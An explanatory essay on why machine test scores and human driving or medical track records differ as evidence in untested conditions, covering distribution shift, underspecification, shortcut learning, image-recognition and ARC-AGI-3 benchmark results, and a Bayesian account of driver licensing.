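# What machine test results and human track records tell us about new conditions

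## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Regulators, hospitals and the public often have to decide whether to trust a driver, a doctor or a machine in untested conditions. They mostly trust people without much thought, but many hesitate to trust a machine, even one that did just as well on the test. The usual reason is that people fail in familiar ways, while a machine can fail in ways nobody expected. Judging that reason requires research on machine learning, human performance, driving and medical diagnosis.

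The British driving test shows how the trust works for people. According to the government's page *What happens during the test*, a candidate drives for around 40 minutes, never on a motorway, and can start driving as soon as they pass. Another government page, *If your test is cancelled or there's bad weather*, rules out tests on icy roads and in flooding, thick fog or high winds, and *Bad weather and driving tests*, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), adds snow. Yet the ordinary licence has no weather restrictions. Someone who passed on a dry morning in June is allowed to drive through snow in January, or through a town centre on the day of a parade.

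Statistically, a driving test with no serious faults is very weak evidence that the driver is safe. A driver who commits serious faults at random, on average one every 13 minutes, would still get through 40 minutes without one about one time in twenty. Lessons, a theory test and a minimum age add something, but none of them gives the learner experience of driving in a flood, so most of our trust in a new driver must come from something else.

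Proposals for machines have been less generous. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (2015), a University of Michigan news release, describes a scheme for vehicles whose manufacturer is confident in them except at night and in snow. Such a vehicle would get a provisional licence that excluded those conditions until an updated version passed an unrestricted test. Henry Liu, an engineer at the same university, later called for a driver's test for automated vehicles. Fortune (2024) reported that he expected the test to keep poor performers off the road but acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes.

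### The argument

The case for treating the two differently has four premises:

1. A test or a track record (the observed successes and failures of a person or system in real use) is direct evidence only about conditions like those it sampled.
2. For people, there is further support for extending the result to untested conditions. They share a cognitive architecture, the basic organization of perception, memory, attention and reasoning, and everyone has long experience of other people.
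3. Machines lack comparable support.
4. Human failures are familiar, so others can predict them and guard against them. Machine failures are not.

The conclusion is that equal measured performance is weaker evidence for the machine than for the person once conditions are new.

This claim is about evidence, so it can be true even if the machine is in fact the better driver in snow. The machine's makers could also supply the missing evidence, for instance by testing in snow, and they can test a machine far more than anyone can test a learner. The conclusion follows from the first three premises alone. The fourth matters mostly after an error, when somebody has to notice it and limit the harm.

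### What a test score guarantees

For machines, the first premise is close to textbook statistics. Most of the machines at issue use neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, into an output, such as "pneumonia", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight that scales the number passing along it. An algorithm sets these weights. Developers supply many examples, usually with the right answers attached (the training data), and the algorithm adjusts the weights repeatedly to shrink the errors, as *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) describes.

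Success on the training data proves little about how a model will do on new data. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, points out that a deep network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on the next sample. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and use it to estimate how often the finished model is right. They should not also use it to choose the model, because the estimate will then tend to be too high.

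What we can infer from a test result depends on the distribution, which is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that a test or a working day draws from. A taxi in Phoenix mostly drives on dry roads, and a diabetes clinic mostly sees patients with diabetes. If the test cases are a random sample from some distribution, the model's success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases from the same distribution. With 500 errors in 10,000 cases, the error rate is 5 per cent, give or take about 0.4 of a percentage point. Grote and colleagues note that the theory behind this estimate provides no guarantee for cases from a different distribution. Nor does it predict that the model will fail on them.

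Clinicians seem to understand this without the mathematics. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, most participants wanted to be able to compare the patient in front of them with the population the model was trained on.

The driving test does not meet the statistician's condition even for people, because examiners choose the route and cancel the test in bad weather. The argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise.

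### Why people might be different

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a short exam can show whether a person understands a concept. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Let *F*<sub>h</sub> be the set of ways people interpret a concept, including the right one. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person whose interpretation is in *F*<sub>h</sub> can answer correctly only if that interpretation is the right one. If people's misunderstandings are few and orderly, keystones are short, and an examiner can learn a great deal from a few answers.

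Now let *F*<sub>l</sub> be the corresponding set for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. If it contains misunderstandings that no person has, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Its score on a random sample of exam questions would still predict its score on further questions of that kind, but would not reliably predict how it does on anything else. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the exam is valid for models if the two sets are the same. It would be enough for the models' set to lie inside the human one.

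On this account, human test results carry over to new conditions partly because human errors are familiar. But the account covers only understanding, and driving takes more than that. A driver may know what ice does to a car and still brake too hard. The claim that human misunderstandings are few also rests here on an example and the general success of exams, since nobody has counted them.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill gives the closest published statement of the whole argument. He concedes that human decision-making is opaque, but says its opacity is stable and uniform across people, who evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill does not think that being human matters in itself. He says the relevant difference might vanish if there were a single kind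 of AI that changed slowly, had been observed for a long time and was as predictable as people. He also thinks nobody should entrust decisions to humans if they were as varied and fast-changing as AI. This framing is helpful because it turns the second and third premises into factual claims that could prove true or false, though Hill asserts the facts more than he documents them.

Medical writers make similar claims. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection* contrasts practitioners, who "can subconsciously adapt" to changing patients, with data-driven diagnosis, which needs close monitoring and periodic updates. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* is more careful and says only that people are presumed, "rightly or wrongly", to have common sense beyond what the driving test covers.

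Duede defends something like the third premise on other grounds. When a mathematician vouches for a theorem, a physicist who cannot follow the proof may still rely on it, because other experts can check the proof. A neural network's output comes with no reasons that experts could check in this way, so a good test record would have to justify the same trust by itself, and Duede argues that it cannot. He does think scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but on different grounds from those for trusting an expert. The contrast fits a doctor explaining a diagnosis better than a driver, who rarely gives reasons for braking.

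The argument about evidence doesn't settle whether machines should meet a stricter standard, which also depends on costs and alternatives. Hill concludes that they should, for transparency in particular. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions are already held to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, perhaps because people overrate how transparent human decisions are.

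### What "new conditions" means

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in a system's training or testing and the mix it meets in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its users had to switch it off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the changed mix of patients.

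Shifts come in several kinds. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the outcome or right answer, and *p* for probability.

With **changed inputs** (covariate shift), *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y*|*x*), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues' example is a camera system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye damage from diabetes could not grade many of the images from poorly lit clinics in Thailand.

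**Changed frequency of outcomes** (label shift) means that *p*(*y*) changes, but cases with a given outcome look as they did before. For example, there are more pedestrians outside a stadium than on a suburban road, but each looks much the same. In medicine, this shift can make most of a model's alarms false even though its error rates haven't changed. Consider a model that detects 90 per cent of ill patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 340 people, of whom 270 are ill. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 are ill, it flags 108, of whom 9 are ill.

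In **concept shift**, the relation between inputs and answers changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. For example, most American cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York generally does not. A model trained on data from before vaccination to predict COVID-19 deaths would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards, according to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*.

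The last kind is the hardest to repair. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that the usual corrections, such as reweighting the data, assume that part of the old pattern still holds, but here the learned rule has become wrong. People's advantage over machines is also least obvious here, because a visitor who has never heard of New York's rule will turn right on red too.

Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that when hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes during the pandemic, both the frequencies of the codes and the relations between them changed, and older prediction models got worse. Writers also disagree about how to classify shifts. Freiesleben and Grote treat the changing symptoms of COVID-19 as a label shift, but by Hodge and colleagues' definitions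 this looks more like a changed relation.

A case is **out-of-distribution** if it is unlike those the system was trained or tested on. Examples are a Chinese traffic sign for a car built for Europe and a COVID-19 chest X-ray for a model from 2018. An **edge case** is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary features, that the system must still handle. One example is a mounted police officer at a parade waving cars through a red light. Another is appendicitis with pain on the left, in a patient whose organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. Duede notes that many domains have so many kinds of edge case that a large test set can include the more common ones and still miss many others.

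A claim of **robustness** means little unless it says what the system is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote's definition has four parts: a target *T* that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes that count, and a tolerance α. The target is robust if every change *m* in the domain moves *T* by at most α. A pedestrian detector might be robust to rain up to a stated intensity, losing no more than one percentage point in detections. A model that reads chest X-rays might be robust to a change of scanner, within a similar limit. A single scanner in the domain that breaks the limit makes the claim false, even if hospitals rarely use it.

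**Brittleness** is a large loss of performance after a change that would cause a competent person little trouble. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes it as a tendency to be easily fooled, and the clearest examples involve deliberate fooling. Freiesleben and Grote cite a coloured patch that disabled the motion-sensing part of a self-driving car's vision, and noise invisible to people that made a model classify moles as malignant with high confidence. Because the definition uses human performance as the standard, people don't call human drivers brittle for struggling in the dark, even though darkness hampers a laser rangefinder far less.

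### Three separate questions

Arguments about trust in machines tend to confuse three questions: how often a system errs, how well people know its error rate, and whether its errors resemble human ones. If a radiologist and a model both miss 5 per cent of tumours, they are equal on the first question.

The model may well be ahead on the second as long as conditions stay the same, because its developers can run it on 10,000 random cases in an afternoon, and few radiologists have ever been audited on that many. The radiologist may be ahead at a new hospital with different scanners and patients. Neither rate has been measured there, and the first three premises imply that the radiologist's old rate is a safer guide to the new one than the model's is.

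The third question can have yet another answer. The model may find faint tumours that the radiologist overlooks but miss a large one that any student would see. Colleagues will find such errors hard to anticipate, but they may also gain more from the model as a second reader because it fails on different patients.

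## Why a test score can fail when conditions change

The first premise of the argument is that a test result is direct evidence only about conditions like those it sampled. For a machine, this follows mostly from arithmetic, because a test score is an average over different types of case and can change when the mix of types changes.

### The sum behind a score

Sort a system's cases into types, such as "pedestrian by day" and "pedestrian in fog". Write *f*<sub>i</sub> for the share of cases that belong to type *i*, and *e*<sub>i</sub> for the system's error rate on that type. The expected error *E* is the sum, over all types, of frequency times error rate:

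*E* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>*e*<sub>n</sub>

A random held-out test estimates *E* for the mix of cases it was drawn from. Two systems can have the same total error but different error rates on the kinds of cases in that mix.

Suppose model A errs on 1% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, while model B errs on 1.39% of each. If 1 case in 100 is rare, A's expected error is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%, the same as B's. If both models are then used where 20 cases in 100 are rare, A's expected error rises to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%, while B's stays at 1.39%.

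| Share of rare cases | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 1.39% |
| 1% (the test) | 1.39% | 1.39% |
| 5% | 2.95% | 1.39% |
| 20% | 8.80% | 1.39% |

Neither model changes from one row to the next. The top row shows that a shift can also help, since A is the better choice wherever the rare cases never come up.

A careful developer could have caught A's weakness. A random test of 10,000 cases would include about 100 rare ones, and A would get about 40 of those wrong. But the developer would have to think to check the rare type separately, and the test would have to contain enough examples of it. If a type makes up one case in 100,000, a random test of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

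A test score can still limit how high the error could go after conditions change. If no type of case becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in the test, and the error rate within each type stays the same, then *E* cannot rise above *k* times its old value. In the example, the rare cases become 20 times as common, so the limit is 27.8 per cent, well above the 8.8 per cent that A reaches. There is no such *k* for a type that was missing from the test. If 5 per cent of model B's cases in use are of an untested type, its overall error could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 per cent, and its test score doesn't show which end is more likely.

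Sometimes a system changes the mix of cases it handles. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that predicted which loan applicants would default and was at first fair across social groups. Better-off applicants learned to game it, and after a few months the model was assigning higher interest rates to marginalized groups.

A learner driver's error rate is the same kind of sum, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to treat people and machines differently. A reason would have to come from what else we know about their error rates on untested types.

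### Fifty networks with one score

Training can produce model A even when it could have produced B, because the training algorithm reduces total error on the training data, and the two models can have equal error there. Underspecification means that many different models do equally well on the test but would behave differently elsewhere.

Underspecification differs from overfitting because an underspecified model may do very well on held-out cases, while an overfitted one will do badly, which is why a held-out test is good at catching overfitting. Grote and colleagues illustrate overfitting with curves. A straight line through a set of points hardly moves if one point shifts, but a more flexible curve may bend sharply to follow that point and then miss the next ones.

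The idea in this form comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues, 2020). One of the paper's examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days *D* that an infection lasts. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, so early data can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with *D* = 4 gives the same early growth as β = 0.35 with *D* = 10, so testing both versions on more data from the opening weeks would not distinguish them. But about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and about 36 per cent in the second.

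They then showed the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracies were almost identical on the ordinary ImageNet test, but the spread was many times wider on deliberately degraded photographs, such as pixelated ones. In a medical experiment, models that graded diabetic eye disease about equally well on images from familiar cameras differed more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from their training.

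Nobody had designed the better copies to be better. A company that trains one network and ships it has in effect picked one of the fifty at random, and would have seen the same test score whichever it picked. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests to distinguish the copies, but these cover only the stresses that somebody thinks to include.

Statisticians had already noticed that very different models can fit the same data. Freiesleben and Grote refer to this as the "Rashomon effect", named after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. The experiments with seeds added evidence that these differences matter in practice, even between networks with the same design and training data.

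### How a network learns the wrong cue

Underspecification allows a network to rely on the wrong cues, which usually happens through shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

A network might be trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. Training rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would be right for 95 per cent of these photographs.

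Green ground is easy for the training algorithm to pick up because it fills much of the picture and looks similar across photographs, while a cow's outline changes with posture, distance and camera angle. So the network may well learn the colour first. After that, only the unusual 5 per cent of photographs still push it towards using the animal's shape, and a large network can memorize many of those instead.

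The held-out test doesn't expose the problem, because it comes from the same collection and 95 per cent of its cows are on grass too. In the formula's terms, a network that used only the ground would have an error rate of 100 per cent on cows on sand, but their frequency of 5 per cent would hide it. On a beach, the network would get every cow wrong. Real networks combine several cues and fail less completely, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes recognition software that identified cows in alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on beaches. The paper's main experiment used pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. Models that did well on new pictures from the cameras in their training set did much worse on pictures from new locations, where the same species appeared against different backgrounds.

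Freiesleben and Grote give a medical counterpart, a model that detected pneumonia partly from hooks at the edges of the X-rays.

Cues other than the object itself can be useful, so removing them all is too simple a fix. Grass makes a cow more likely, and a farmer looking through fog would use it too. Grote and colleagues note that, outside the clearest cases, it can be hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship threatens robustness or supports it. That depends on whether the relationship will hold in the next place the model is used, which the training data may not show. They describe making a model robust as trial and error involving outside data, knowledge of the subject and repeated retraining.

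### New photographs of familiar things

Researchers began to measure how much scores drop by testing models on new photographs of the same categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, following the original method as closely as they could. This should have been about the mildest shift possible, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models.

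Part of that fall came from a fault in the new test. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise in the way Recht's team matched the difficulty of old and new photographs had made the new ones harder. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point fall unexplained. However, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs, Mania and colleagues, 2020), five trained people labeled photographs from both sets and were equally accurate on each, while every model did worse on the new one. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully. If the new photographs were harder, they were harder in a way that affected models much more than trained people, which is close to the definition of brittleness.

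In Recht's results, the models that did best on the old photographs were, with few exceptions, also the best on the new ones. A test score can therefore be useful evidence about conditions it did not sample, although the statistics don't guarantee it. Nobody could have predicted from the old scores how far performance would fall on the new photographs.

Barbu, Mayo, Alverio and colleagues (2019) tested a larger shift in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph household objects at home in assigned positions, angles and backgrounds, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. This broke the usual link between an object and its surroundings. Leading recognition models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet.

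A different way of training later closed much of the gap. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet and used none of ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, are a real example of models A and B. Both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 32.6 per cent. On sketches of the ImageNet categories, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 25.2 per cent.

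Radford and colleagues also tried adapting CLIP to ImageNet's training photographs. Its ImageNet score rose by 9.2 points, but its average score on the shifted tests fell slightly, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to ImageNet.

CLIP's advantage seems to have come mainly from the variety of its training data, so it is unclear how far the shifted tests measure performance in new conditions. A drawing of a dog is new to a network trained only on photographs, but not to one trained on a large part of the internet. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann, Wiedemer and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained CLIP models on collections with whole styles of image removed, and found that examples of the tested style explained a significant part of the usual performance. This may not matter to somebody choosing a product, since a camera system trained on images of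 snow works better in snow. But because the gains come partly from training on more conditions, they are a weaker guide to performance in conditions the internet does not contain.

Newer systems that combine vision with a language model still took shortcuts in 2025. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, for instance by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 17 per cent accuracy on the counting tasks. They tended to give the number that would be right for the ordinary version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background evidently contributed to the error. The shortcut was to rely on knowledge of how the world usually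 looks, which is right nearly all the time. The models tested are now several generations old, and the figure does not describe their successors.

### Games without instructions

All these tests measure whether a model can recognize familiar things in unfamiliar surroundings. A driver who comes across a flooded junction with the signals out must also work out what to do in a situation that no lesson covered. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a very pure test of that ability, made up of small turn-based games that come without instructions.

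Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step of an ARC-AGI-3 game, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a list of legal moves. It isn't told the objects, rules or goal, so it has to find out by trying which cells belong together, what each move does and what counts as winning. The scoring compares how many moves the system needs with how many people new to the game need. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that human baseline.

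ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The organizers did not select them for skill at puzzles, and every game proved solvable. The human baseline for each level is a demanding standard, set at the median number of moves among those who completed it.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.51 per cent. Two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that an analysis of 160 of their games found three recurring patterns of error. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent. At the start of September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2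 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on the standard setup, with 81.2 per cent.

The gap between the two setups comes from memory. On the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with these two changes, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first.

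Zeng and colleagues improved the scores of existing models even more. Their software makes a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent without any change to its weights, although the higher figure counts the better of two attempts on games where the first went badly.

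A machine's test score reflects the model together with its memory settings and the software around it, and an engineer can change any of these in an afternoon. Nobody can alter a licensed driver in this way. This complicates the idea of a machine's track record, because a hospital or car company that replaces one component of its system has changed the conditions under which the evidence was gathered, even if the patients or roads are the same.

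### What a perfect score shows

The scores show that machines do not always fail when a task is unfamiliar. In the run that ARC Prize compared with its human baseline, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the organizers had expected people to remain more efficient even if machines learned to finish the games.

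The successful systems also did more than recall answers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open-source model, that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Nobody trained its weights on the test games. It tested guesses about a game's rules with short runs of moves, and kept files of those it had confirmed and those it had ruled out. Astra kept similar records in its own algebraic shorthand. In one experiment where it could write code, it built a program to check its predictions against what it observed. A network that relies on green ground has no comparable way to discover its mistake.

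Even abstract tasks call for caution. The individual games in the hidden test set were new to the models, but the type of game was no longer new by the autumn, because public examples had been available for months. A model may benefit from knowing the type without having seen any of the test items. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous competition, discusses a form of overfitting that depends on such background knowledge.

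Scores on two tests of novelty were also a poor guide to scores on a third. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, each have 97.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test. On the second, which like the first uses static puzzles, GPT-5.6 was slightly ahead, with 92.5 per cent against 90.4. On the third, which uses interactive games, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent and Opus 5 scored 30.16. Grok 4.7, released in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, were almost level on the second test, with 61.4 and 61.3 per cent, but scored 10.05 and 2.82 per cent on the third. Some of these gaps may not be due to the models themselves, because setups make a large difference and the page does not give the setup for each score.

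The rise from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in about five months shows how quickly evidence that machines are brittle goes out of date. A critic who relied on the March result in September would have been describing systems that the leading companies had already replaced. A good record goes out of date too. Hill objected that AI systems change fast while people do not, and a regulator who has watched one model for a year may need to assess the next version afresh.

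Driving and diagnosis also depend on perception, which ARC-AGI-3 mostly leaves out by design. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games isolate abstract reasoning. Every cell in the grid has exactly one of 16 values, and the system receives that value without error. On the road, glare and spray can obscure a windscreen camera's view, and a van can hide half of a cyclist. If the camera system misses the cyclist and reports an empty road, the driving system will plan from that error, however well it reasons.

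The games also have fixed rules, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and a system can learn from useless moves and lose only some efficiency. A self-driving car can't drive at a shape to find out whether it is a pedestrian or a shadow, and it has perhaps a second to decide. ARC Prize says that the test has a narrow scope and does not represent the complexity of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, was impressed by Astra's use of explicit models of its surroundings. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the robustness of that ability the key open question and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

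Robot tests provide some evidence that is closer to field conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's account of how Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots, including on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Anthropic's examples include solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a public test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models run with the same software and most systems built specially for robots. This is a real advance on tests that use coloured grids, because the model has to find the objects in a picture before it can act on them. But the ranking doesn't measure how often the model fails, and the simulation leaves out problems such as dirty cameras unless someone programs them in.

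## What a licence tells us about situations the test left out

An engineer who wants to know how a machine copes with fog has to test it in fog or something very like it. Licensing authorities don't test learner drivers this way, and the argument's second premise, that people share a cognitive architecture, gives a reason why they don't have to.

### The inference behind a licence

For decades, licensed drivers have met floods, parades and broken traffic lights, and most have coped. A learner who passes the test joins this population and so will probably cope too. On this reasoning, the test doesn't have to include a flood, because people have already seen how drivers of this kind handle floods.

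This would explain why driving tests leave out so much. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, write that most American tests check eyesight, knowledge of the rules and physical skill at the controls. People differ in all of these. No American jurisdiction tested whether candidates could recognize a fallen power line or a flooded road, "presumably because all humans are skilled in that area". Computers in 2015 were poor at it, so Sivak and Schoettle wanted a test for machines to include it. Computer vision has improved enormously since then, but an examiner still can't leave out a skill by assuming that all candidates have it unless somebody has checked.

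The minimum age follows the same logic. A twelve-year-old who drove perfectly for 40 minutes would still not get a licence, because twelve-year-olds as a group lack judgement that the test doesn't measure.

According to *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, human drivers are presumed to have common sense, but automated vehicles are not and probably should not be. Engineers are trying to build common sense into these vehicles, so an examiner who presumed it would fail to test the ability most in doubt. Few human learners need to be taught when to leave a roundabout, but Sivak and Schoettle mention an early Google car that kept circling its first one, presumably because the other drivers were too aggressive for it.

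Some evidence for the presumption comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. The Next Web (2021) describes a plan by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to test programs for common sense with similar experiments. People seem to share basic expectations about objects from a very early age, but this is only weak evidence of how a driver would handle a flooded junction.

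The inference also works only if other drivers have already faced the situation that is new to this driver. If none have, there is no track record to rely on, and trust has to rest on people's general ability to adapt, which needs to be tested in experiments.

### The inference in numbers

Suppose a new driver and an automated car have passed the same test, and neither has encountered a flooded junction. Each has an unknown chance of handling one safely. A standard way to describe uncertainty about that chance is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values from 0 to 1. Its two settings, *a* and *b*, act roughly like counts of earlier successes and failures, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* new successes and *f* new failures, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*).

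In this example with invented figures, the estimate for the human starts at Beta(95, 5), based on other licensed drivers, with a mean of 0.95. There is no such evidence for the machine, so its estimate starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely and has a mean of 0.50. If the machine then handles 20 flooded junctions without a failure, its estimate moves to Beta(21, 1), with a mean of 21/22, or about 0.955. That is about the same as the mean for the human, who still hasn't driven in a flood.

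The machine's rate is still less certain than the human's. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is below 0.87, while the corresponding threshold for the human is 0.91. The next table shows what happens if both candidates get the same direct trials with the same results.

| Direct trials at flooded junctions | Human's expected success rate | Machine's expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.500 |
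| 20, all successful | 0.958 | 0.955 |
| 100, of which 90 successful | 0.925 | 0.892 |
| 1,000, of which 900 successful | 0.905 | 0.899 |

By the last row, the starting points hardly matter. Borrowed evidence matters most when there is little direct evidence, as with nearly every newly licensed driver.

The machine's flat starting point makes a success rate near 10 per cent as likely as one near 90, which hardly anyone would believe about a real car. Someone who had seen the car handle heavy rain well might start from Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80, and 20 successes would then raise the estimate to 28/30, or 0.93. If they knew instead that its sensors could not distinguish deep water from shallow, they might start from Beta(1, 9), and the same 20 successes would raise the estimate to only 21/30, or 0.70.

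The human's starting point also assumes something about how much drivers differ from one another. Beta(9.5, 0.5) has the same mean as Beta(95, 5), 0.95, but it implies that about 4 per cent of drivers handle fewer than four in five flooded junctions safely, whereas almost no driver is that bad under Beta(95, 5). Observing another million drivers would give a more precise average but wouldn't make drivers any more alike. The size of *a* + *b* therefore expresses the second premise as a number. It is larger when people are more alike, which makes the average a better guide to the next person.

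### Duede's case against relying on the record

Duede would not accept that 20 successes, or even 20,000, are enough on their own to justify this trust in the machine. Duede considers two records that might justify relying on deep learning, which is the training of networks with many layers.

The first is the record of deep learning as a whole, which is the closest equivalent a new machine has to the population a human driver joins. Duede rejects it because nobody can count all the failed attempts to train a good model, and because those failures would be little evidence about a particular model. A low *a* + *b* for machines makes sense on this view.

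The second is one model's own test results. Here Duede cites underspecification and the large number of rare events in many real domains. Scientists could choose between equally accurate models if they could see which principles each one follows, but trained networks are too opaque for that.

Scientists trust some instruments they don't understand. Astronomers in the seventeenth century could not explain how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus long before anyone knew about pH. Duede explains this trust by the physical process that tied these instruments to what they measured. In a Geiger counter, for example, a radioactive particle sets off a cascade of electrons, and it will always do so under the right conditions. Scientists trust computer simulations for a different reason. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but its programmers know the mathematical principles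 behind it and when those principles apply. Duede argues that a neural network has neither kind of support, since its output comes from a learned function whose principles nobody can state.

Duede objects to treating the network as an expert because nobody can check its reasons. The objection still holds when software highlights the pixels that most affected an answer. Such software only estimates how the answer would change if the picture did, whereas colleagues judging an expert's claim don't have to guess at the reasons.

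The litmus example fits Duede's argument poorly, because the alchemists trusted litmus largely for its record of success. A car's camera also has a physical connection to the road. Behaviour between the tested points is a better contrast. A thermometer that reads correctly at 10 and 20 degrees is unlikely to misread 15, whereas a network that is right about two photographs may be wrong about a third that looks much like both. But this is a difference of degree, and more testing can reduce it.

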